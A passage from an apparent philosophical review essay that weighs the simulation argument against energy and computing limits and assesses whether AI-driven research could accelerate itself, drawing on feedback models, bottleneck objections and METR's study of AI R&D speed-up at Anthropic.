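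*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists other possible traces, including rounding errors in the laws of physics and shortcuts that save computing, which we would observe as quantum phenomena. The shortcuts are weak evidence unless somebody predicts a new one before it is observed, because almost any strange feature of physics can be explained as a way to save computing. And if the simulators can edit the memory of anyone who notices an error, a failed search is not evidence against a simulation.

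Some things would still be hard to fake. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, so if a quantum computer inside the simulation finds them, the simulators have to find them too or tamper with everyone who checks. An unexplained limit on the size of problems that quantum computers can solve would therefore be some evidence of a simulation. The absence of a limit would be little evidence against one, because the simulators could have quantum computers of their own.

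Bostrom suggests a less direct test. Anything that makes his first two alternatives less likely makes the third more likely, so the simulation hypothesis would gain support if our civilisation came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger. He also thinks a decisive experiment would be unwise, because simulators who wanted to study an undisturbed civilisation might shut down one that had discovered them.

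A different type of reply uses reversible computing to dispute how much energy a simulation would need. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer need not erase anything if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Vazza accepts this in a footnote but says that error correction has to erase bits, since it turns many faulty states into a single correct one. Cannon, in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, answers that reversible machines might correct errors using far less energy.

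Even if Cannon is right, reversible computing would help little with Vazza's coarser simulation of Earth, where the delay comes from the limit on speed. It could reduce the energy needed for each of Bostrom's simulations to far below 12 terawatt-hours. Engineers can test the idea by trying to build such machines and measuring their heat, so only astronomical tests would become weaker. Sandberg notes that waste heat might make an advanced civilisation's computers detectable. Reversible computers would give off less of it, so the absence of such heat would be weaker evidence that posthuman civilisations are rare.

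The last reply is that the simulators live in a universe with different physics. Vazza explored this by generating a million imaginary universes, varying six physical constants over 40 orders of magnitude each. He looked for universes where the coarser simulation of Earth could run in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, scaled to local conditions. He found some, but their constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't claim that anyone could live there.

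The reply that the simulators' universe may have different physics concedes the most. Vazza points out that conscious creatures in the game *Pac-Man* could never work out gravity or a third dimension from what they saw. If the outside physics can be anything, no observation made inside can count against the simulation. Even Cannon, who rejects Vazza's conclusion, agrees that imagining alien physics tells us little about our own prospects. The reply also weakens the link with Bostrom's argument, because an ancestor simulation recreates the simulators' own past, and simulators whose past had different physics would have no reason to give their simulated ancestors ours.

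Bostrom mentions exotic physics as a possibility, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If we are not simulated, he argues, our measurements show what computers in the real world can do, and they suggest that vast numbers of simulations are feasible. If we are simulated, the third alternative is already true.

In a post on Mastodon, Vazza (2026) stood by his result. He said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and that he could find no way to test "solipsistic" versions or those set in entirely different universes. This is a fair description of his paper, but it leaves out Bostrom's version, which contains billions of minds and runs on ordinary physics. That version would need a definite amount of computing power, and an engineer could learn a good deal about whether anyone will ever be able to supply it.

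### Winfield's case against both arguments

Winfield uses energy requirements to argue against both the singularity and the simulation hypothesis. Against the singularity, he criticises the idea of producing human-level AI by artificial evolution, which Chalmers had mentioned as one possible route. Winfield starts from a simulated robot with 302 neurons, as many as a nematode worm has. It uses about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times as much as a real worm. He then scales up to a human number of neurons and synapses, allows for the longer testing that more complex creatures need, and guesses that simulating and testing one human-level candidate would take 0.1 exajoules.

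Because evolution needs many candidates, Winfield multiplies the energy estimate by a million to cover generations, population sizes, other species evolving alongside and failed attempts, and calls this factor very optimistic. The total is 100,000 exajoules, about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

Winfield's figure of 0.1 exajoules looks much too high for recent hardware. Running a brain for twenty years at 10¹⁷ operations a second, Bostrom's highest estimate, takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At the H100's efficiency that is 4 × 10¹³ joules, less than a two-thousandth of Winfield's figure, which cuts the 200 years to about a month. The factor of a million could be too low by at least as much, since natural evolution tried far more than a million individuals. His estimate therefore gives good reason to expect blind evolution to take a lot of energy, but the figure of 200 years is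 too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

Winfield's estimate also has little bearing on the AI that people have built. Developers trained today's models on text and tasks that people had already produced, adjusting one network a little at a time in the direction that reduces its errors, rather than evolving models from random beginnings. At the H100's efficiency, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would use 7 × 10¹⁴ joules, about 140 million times less than Winfield's total. Winfield also lists design and reverse-engineering as alternatives to evolution, so his figure isn't a limit on AI in general. The electricity and chips that current AI needs are a separate and more pressing constraint.

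Against the simulation hypothesis, Winfield conjectures that simulating any complex system *x* in a non-trivial way takes more energy than *x* itself uses:

*e*(sim(*x*)) > *e*(*x*).

Simulating the whole universe would then take more energy than the universe contains. Besides the worm, Winfield's evidence is the 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. Lee burned about 170 Calories in two hours, and Winfield says that AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy. But AlphaGo played the same game by a different method rather than simulating Lee, so the comparison shows how inefficient one machine was, not how much energy it would take to simulate a person.

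The conjecture is probably true of simulations at full detail but false of less detailed ones. Vazza's formula implies that, even at 1 K, describing every internal state of an object heavier than about 25 protons takes more energy than the object contains. But a computer can forecast a hurricane with a tiny fraction of the hurricane's energy, because it tracks almost nothing about the air except averages.

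A simulated brain has to be much more detailed than a weather forecast, but like a forecast it can leave some things out. At 10¹⁷ operations a second and one erasure per operation, Landauer's limit puts the minimum power at 0.0003 watts. A living brain uses 20 watts, so physics would allow a simulation to run on about a 70,000th of that, although an H100-style machine would need 70 kilowatts.

Winfield also expects each additional 1 per cent of fidelity to take more resources than the one before, and suspects that perfect fidelity would take infinite resources. To the reply that a simulation only has to be good enough, he objects that we find more detail whenever we look deeper into the universe, and that the Voyager 1 spacecraft left the solar system without hitting the edge of the simulation. A simulation that produced detail only when someone looked would meet this objection, but, as already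 described, it would also make the hypothesis harder to test. For Voyager, the simulators would need to supply only the small amount of data it sends home.

Even if Winfield's conjecture held for every human being, it would not stop Bostrom's simulators. A person uses about 100 watts, so 100 billion people living 50 years each use 1.5 × 10²² joules. If simulating them took 2,000 times as much energy, as with the worm, it would take 3 × 10²⁵ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a tenth of a second. If it took 50,000 times as much, as with AlphaGo, the Sun would give off enough energy in two seconds.

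## Judging whether AI progress can speed itself up

Unlike the simulation argument, the singularity argument requires the premise that better AI will speed up AI research enough for each improvement to arrive sooner than the one before. For Chalmers, this depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems.

### Progress that costs more every year

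Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

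Moore's law held despite a similar decline in research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). The industry kept up the pace by doing about eighteen times as much research. Anyone who extrapolated the transistor trend was therefore also assuming, usually without saying so, that research budgets would keep growing.

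AI progress depends on growing inputs too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it published a slower figure in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

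Shortages of money, memory chips and power could slow AI progress further. An input that takes 1 per cent of world output and triples in cost every year would take 81 per cent after four years. AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of the available memory chip capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, more than many power stations produce.

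If hardware growth slows, AI progress slows too unless software makes up the difference. The singularity argument is therefore hardest to defend if computing power stops growing and AI has only its own software to improve.

### The feedback model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models this case. It assumes that AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, that computing power stays fixed, and that the amount of research rises in proportion to the quality of the software. The outcome depends mainly on the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

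The reasoning takes four steps:

1. One doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it.
3. After each doubling, the AI does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

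| *r* | Research needed, compared with the doubling before | Successive doubling times (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 | Infinite after 58 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 | Growth that keeps slowing |

The top row shows hyperbolic growth, the same kind of growth that made the population formula reach infinity in 2026. An infinite number of doublings fits into less than five years. In the bottom row, the software keeps improving for ever, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

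Software can't improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to their model. Each doubling of the software's efficiency lowers *r* by a fixed amount, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose *r* starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, a millionfold improvement. The doubling time then falls from 12 months to 5.6 by the seventh doubling, starts to lengthen, and is back above 12 months by the twelfth. Growth therefore follows a sigmoid, and the explosion is its steep part. They guess that the real ceiling is between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the first AI that can do all the research, and call this a massive uncertainty.

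They also allow for crowding, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Crowding lowers *r* and makes every change of pace more gradual. If *r* is still 1.5 but the rate of useful research rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, the doubling times run 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 months and so on, and the full series adds up to nine years instead of five.

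They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent. They also estimate a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. They describe all this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the exact numbers.

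Much of that progress would come from the immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research, rather than from the feedback, so an AI developer could make very fast progress for a year without an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become about eight times as fast as soon as this happens. They assume that software efficiency has doubled about every seven months in recent years, so the first doubling after automation would take less than a month. Even with *r* at 0.7, where the feedback fades, efficiency would double nearly six times in the first year, a 56-fold gain, compared with about threefold in an ordinary year.

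### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's first objection to the proportionality thesis is that ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up ("fishing-out"), no matter who is looking, so replacing people with AI won't prevent this. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Ideas do get harder to find, but the AI's research speed compounds as well. In the model with *r* at 1.5, the research needed for a doubling is about 100 times as great after ten doublings, and the AI does research 1,024 times as fast. With *r* at 0.7, the research needed is 20,000 times as great, so the same increase in speed is far too small. The objection succeeds only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, and the general rule that good ideas run out can't establish that.

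Thorstad's main example even supports the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. (In steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as yearly effort.) Dividing the doublings in transistor counts by the doublings in effort gives an *r* of about 5. Semiconductor research did not explode, because people did it and more transistors do not create more researchers. If the number of researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, this *r* would have meant strong acceleration. Whether intelligence grows as fast as transistor counts is a separate problem.

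Thorstad's second objection is that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In AI research, experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow tenth. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million brilliant programs sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

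Cunningham and colleagues describe two further ways in which the feedback could stall. First, AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms. Suppose that two processes each take half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency not quite doubles, and further work on the same process gains almost nothing. They call this a growth spurt. Second, many new algorithms may help only in very large training runs. With hardware fixed, a developer could have excellent algorithms but too little computing power to benefit from them.

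This objection is stronger than the one about ideas, but Thorstad overstates it when he writes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. In his own example, the process still becomes ten times as fast. The bottleneck rules out unlimited acceleration, but a decade of AI progress in one year might matter just as much to the people living through it.

Third, Thorstad criticises the example Chalmers gave to support the thesis, which is the supposedly modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person. He points out that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to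 design a computer. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person small when the evidence for its size is what Turing designed. These criticisms seem decisive against the example, though the thesis might still be true for other reasons.

### A weaker singularity, and copies of one researcher

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered such criticisms in their paper *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is better supported and less vulnerable to the objections. They argue that the weak version is nearly as alarming for anyone worried about safety. This is plausible because the year of 56-fold progress described above needs no sustained acceleration.

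They also defend the strong version, using measurements of past software improvement and a model of when growth would take off. By default, the number of AI researchers in the model is proportional to effective compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency). One critic objected that a second copy of a program adds less than a second person would, because it has the same training and ideas as the first. The critic's example was that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times does not make the best idea five times as good.

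Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a laboratory that can either copy a researcher, Ava, or hire more people. New hires come from a limited pool, so their average quality falls as the laboratory hires more, while every copy is as good as Ava. The copies can also retrain and develop their own ideas. The critic agreed that a few Avas would achieve more than one, but expected that in a company staffed only by Avas, they would all have the same blind spots.

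Both are probably right about the numbers of copies they have in mind, but the model depends on very large numbers. Its values of *r* already include ordinary crowding, so only the extra loss from the copies being alike matters here. If 1,000 copies did only the work of 250 different people, and the loss continued at that rate, *r* would have to be above 1.25, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. This modest change puts the threshold above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2.

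### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress with no growth in staff or computing, and find that it could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year
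- the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points gained for each unit of growth in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5

The middle number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

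To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold even though they regard fourfold as an overestimate. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

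The conclusion is less secure than it looks because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The next table keeps the paper's other figures and changes only this rate, using estimates the paper lists.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
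| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, their estimate of 9 per cent is above the threshold, so the answer changes. The tenfold estimate is newer than the threefold one and covers the whole process of building a model, not just the first stage of training. But if research effort has also grown faster than they assume, the return to research is lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note about the paper for METR (2026), two of its contributors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

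The loop might also accelerate without leading to the superintelligence that Chalmers describes. To keep it going, AI needs only the narrow ability to find better algorithms, and a computer can often check whether an algorithm is better. Judgment, or skill at messier work, might improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

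### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate these quantities from surveys and public benchmarks. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

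The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how its designers spaced the scores.

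METR had better evidence than this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it took no payment from Anthropic. Readers have to decide how far to trust the judgment of researchers who saw the data but were unsure how to interpret much of it.

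The cause of the speed-up matters more to the singularity argument than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this finding but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in answering Thorstad.

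If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have speeded up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall figure:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute, and compute has not accelerated. Software must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, four- to ninefold.
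3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the figure must be higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their gain from AI at about twelvefold. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because she calls her figure very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers earlier in 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

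The last step of Cotra's calculation also suggests a test. Because ideas get harder to find, AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at twice the old pace. If Anthropic's AI keeps improving but progress stays at that pace, the feedback is only just strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the pace keeps rising without faster growth in computing or staff, that would be real evidence of an *r* above 1. A single doubling of the pace fits either possibility. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can be fast without feeding on itself and can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it accelerate.

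Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps the two questions apart in this way. The study persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. It moved him less on whether an explosion will follow. He divides the loop into three stages:

- *From capability to research labour.* He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
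- *From labour to total research effort.* Labour grew faster while computing did not, and progress still roughly doubled, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing for experiments could still set in later.
- *From research effort to capability.* Some of the recent progress came from new training methods that made improvement easier, so he thinks this link is slightly stronger too.

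He concludes that it "still could go either way". That seems right given the public evidence, though his first two updates depend on METR's view that AI caused most of the speed-up, and the material Anthropic withheld includes the evidence for that view.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing and investment. However, in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent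 gains, The News International reported.

The two companies may use AI differently, so their findings need not conflict. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is what one would expect if some had accelerated and others had not. But DeepMind's experience shows that handing most of the coding to AI is not enough to speed up progress, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its own development.

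Forecasters had mostly expected less. In August 2025 METR asked two groups how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a record of accurate forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had followed the evidence closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

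### Choosing not to build it

Chalmers reasons that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and the circumstances are favourable. He therefore sorts defeaters into two kinds. *Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster. *Motivational defeaters* are a lack of sufficient desire. For example, we or our successors might decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research that could lead to it.

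A motivational defeater can stop an intelligence explosion even if *r* is far above 1, and no measurement of AI can rule one out. Some motivation to slow down already exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, while METR's staff were working at the company, so that safety measures could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports his call alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The speed-up is compatible with his call, because a company can want the whole industry to slow down without wanting to do so alone.

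A developer that stops alone would also achieve less than the feedback model suggests, because companies learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several developers and finds that shared improvements can make AI research as a whole self-sustaining even when no single developer's research is. If one company stopped, the feedback would weaken but might not end.

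Companies can also commit in advance to treating a certain pace of progress as a warning. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's study as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a commitment can restrain a company only if someone can tell when it applies, which is difficult when the measurements are disputed, as they have been over the past year.

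Governments and the public have more power to stop the research, partly because data centres are large and hard to hide. Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. According to figures they take from *The Economist*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Most of that opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence, but it would still slow the growth of computing.

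Preventing a singularity for good is much harder than delaying one, because a permanent ban has to hold every year. If a ban has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting twenty years is 36 per cent. At 99 per cent a year, its chance of lasting a century is about the same. Chalmers allowed centuries for his conclusion, so a motivational defeater, such as a ban, would have to last for centuries to block it. A ten-year ban would be enough to defeat forecasts that name a date, such as Kurzweil's.

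## Getting from many simulated minds to the claim that we are simulated

Like a singularity, ancestor simulations will happen only if someone chooses to build them. If civilisations often become posthuman and run these simulations, simulated people outnumber everyone else. Bostrom still has to explain how those numbers bear on what any one person should believe.

### Why posthumans might all abstain

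Bostrom first considers whether advanced civilisations might all refrain from running ancestor simulations because they think it wrong to create people who will suffer. He doubts it, because we tend to regard the existence of the human race as a great good despite the suffering in it. Even if every civilisation disapproved, each would also need a way to stop the members who disagreed. In a civilisation of a trillion people, if one in a billion had the desire and the means to run ancestor simulations, there would be a thousand simulators.

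Posthumans might also lose the desire to run such simulations, especially if they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. But this is a much more specific prediction than it may seem because, as Bostrom points out, it implies that posthuman societies would contain almost no fairly wealthy, independent individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

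*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, building on Greene's work, adds a self-interested reason for civilisations not to run simulations. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is simulated may depend on computers of limited capacity in a world outside its own. If it runs simulations, the people in them may run their own, and so on. If every civilisation runs ten, there are 100,000 simulations at the fifth level and ten billion at the tenth. Eventually one of them overloads the original computers, or someone at a lower level shuts down the whole branch as a precaution. Either event may destroy the civilisation that started the branch. Prudent civilisations would therefore abstain, and each has reason to do so whatever the others do, unlike countries deciding whether to cut their emissions.

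On his website, Bostrom answers that nearly all civilisations would have to abstain from running simulations. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilisations cared more about simulations than about the risk of being shut down, or if some individuals ran them against their civilisation's interests. Greene noticed that the motive is also unstable. If almost everyone abstains, almost nobody is simulated, so the danger largely disappears and there is little reason left to abstain. Fear of being shut down might reduce the number of simulations, but it doesn't explain well why almost everyone would abstain.

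### Whether one civilisation is enough

Brian Eggleston objects that if humanity is the only civilisation ever to run ancestor simulations, we can't be in one of them, because they lie in our future. On this view, the third alternative follows only if some other civilisation ran simulations before our time.

Cannon (2025), in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, accepts that the argument needs other simulators. To support the claim that they exist, Cannon proposes the principle that if a technology is feasible and beneficial and one civilisation achieves it, others in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will. Cannon's evidence is that similar solutions keep appearing independently. Camera eyes evolved separately in the ancestors of octopuses and of humans, flight evolved in insects, birds and bats, and people invented farming and writing in several places.

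All these cases come from one planet, so they are weak evidence about civilisations elsewhere. The principle also covers civilisations that *will* achieve the technology, while Eggleston requires one that already has.

Cannon may have conceded too much, though. If the people of one original history eventually run a million simulations of it, people in all million and one histories can look at their computers and expect their descendants to run simulations. They can't tell from that expectation which history they are in. Eggleston's objection works only for someone who already knows that they live in the original, which is the point in dispute. One civilisation is therefore enough for the counting if it runs enough simulations.

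The simulators might not be human either. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that aliens might simulate other civilisations to find out how common intelligent life is. If so, we could be simulated even if all our descendants obeyed a ban on simulations. But the formula covers only simulations of the simulators' own ancestors, and nobody knows how often aliens would simulate creatures like us.

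### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom supports the indifference principle with an analogy. Suppose 60 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it. Carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, but the differences give no clue about who carries it. Bostrom thinks the same is true of being simulated, so the principle applies even though no simulated person has a life exactly like yours.

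He also appeals to betting. If 99 per cent of people are simulated, 99 per cent win if everyone bets that they are simulated, but only 1 per cent win if everyone bets that they are not. And if all people were simulated, you could deduce that you were, so it is plausible that your confidence should approach certainty as the fraction approaches 100 per cent.

Principles of indifference have a bad reputation because they can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose all you know about a factory's cubes is that their sides are at most one metre long. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that a side is shorter than half a metre is one half, but if you treat all volumes as equally likely, it is one eighth. Bostrom's principle avoids this problem because it divides credence only among observers, who can be counted, and not among theories of the world.

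He also distinguishes the indifference principle from the premise of the doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will end fairly soon because otherwise we would be among the very earliest humans. That argument requires you to reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, even though you know which century you live in. The indifference principle applies only when you have no information about which group you are in. Lindy's law makes an assumption similar to the doomsday argument's, but about the moment at which someone observes a trend.

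This makes the principle weaker and safer, but someone has to show that we have no such information. The DNA analogy is less helpful here than it looks, because geneticists can find out that the sequence has no effect by comparing carriers with non-carriers, but nobody has compared simulated people with unsimulated ones.

### Weatherson's objections

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) was prepared to grant everything in the argument except the indifference principle, and asked what general rule could justify that principle. The rule can't be that your credence in having any property should match the fraction of people who have it, because you may be sure that you like spaghetti westerns even if few people do. Weatherson uses an invented word to show that restricting the rule to properties you are unsure about doesn't work either.

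Suppose a woman stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Hardly anyone else has had that experience. Call someone a *suman* if they are a human who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't. If 90 per cent of people are simulated, about 90 per cent are also sumans. Under the rule, she should be 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and 90 per cent confident that she is a suman. But nobody who has had the experience can be both, so she could be at most 20 per cent confident that she had it, which is absurd.

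According to Weatherson, the most promising version of the rule is that, before you have any evidence, your credence that you are simulated should match the fraction of people who are. It should stay there if nothing you have learned since bears on the question. Weatherson doubts that this condition is met. We may have no reason to think an experience is likelier for humans than for simulated people, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is equally likely for both. Your evidence might also include more than your experiences. If it includes the fact that light is striking your eyes, then you are not simulated, because a simulated person has no eyes. Weatherson concludes that people who are confident of being human are not irrational, even if they know that most people are simulated.

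Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, and later complained that Weatherson had ignored the arguments for it. But Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, notes that Bostrom and Weatherson agree that the principle constrains only credences that do not yet take the evidence into account.

That leaves a disagreement about the evidence, and Bayes's rule shows how much depends on it:

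odds of being simulated = (simulated people ÷ unsimulated people) × (chance of your evidence if simulated ÷ chance of it if not).

If simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one, your evidence has to be a million times likelier for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one before the odds are even. Bostrom therefore needs to assume only that simulated lives are not wildly different from ours. The formula also deals with the suman example. Once the woman takes her stubbed toe into account, being a suman just means being human, and if the experience is equally likely for humans and simulated people, her credence that she is human is 10 per cent.

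The objection about eyes is harder to answer because it makes the second factor zero, so the number of simulations doesn't matter. It requires a theory, such as the one the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, on which two people can have different evidence even though neither could tell their situations apart. An unsimulated person who relied on this theory would be right to feel confident that they aren't simulated, but every simulated person who reasoned the same way would be wrong and would never find out.

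### Evidence from inside a possible simulation

Birch finds a conflict between two stages of the argument. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about the limits of computing to show that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to assume that our evidence doesn't even show that we have physical hands. Birch thinks we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computing. If so, Bostrom can't consistently rely on the evidence about computing while doubting that we have hands.

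Bostrom argues that our measurements are a good guide if we are not simulated, and that the third alternative is true if we are. Birch replies that this proves only that either I am simulated or one of the three alternatives is true. I could be simulated even if simulations are rare, because the simulators' computers might be far less powerful than ours seem to be. Bostrom cannot infer from this weaker conclusion that someone who rejects the first two alternatives should be confident of being simulated.

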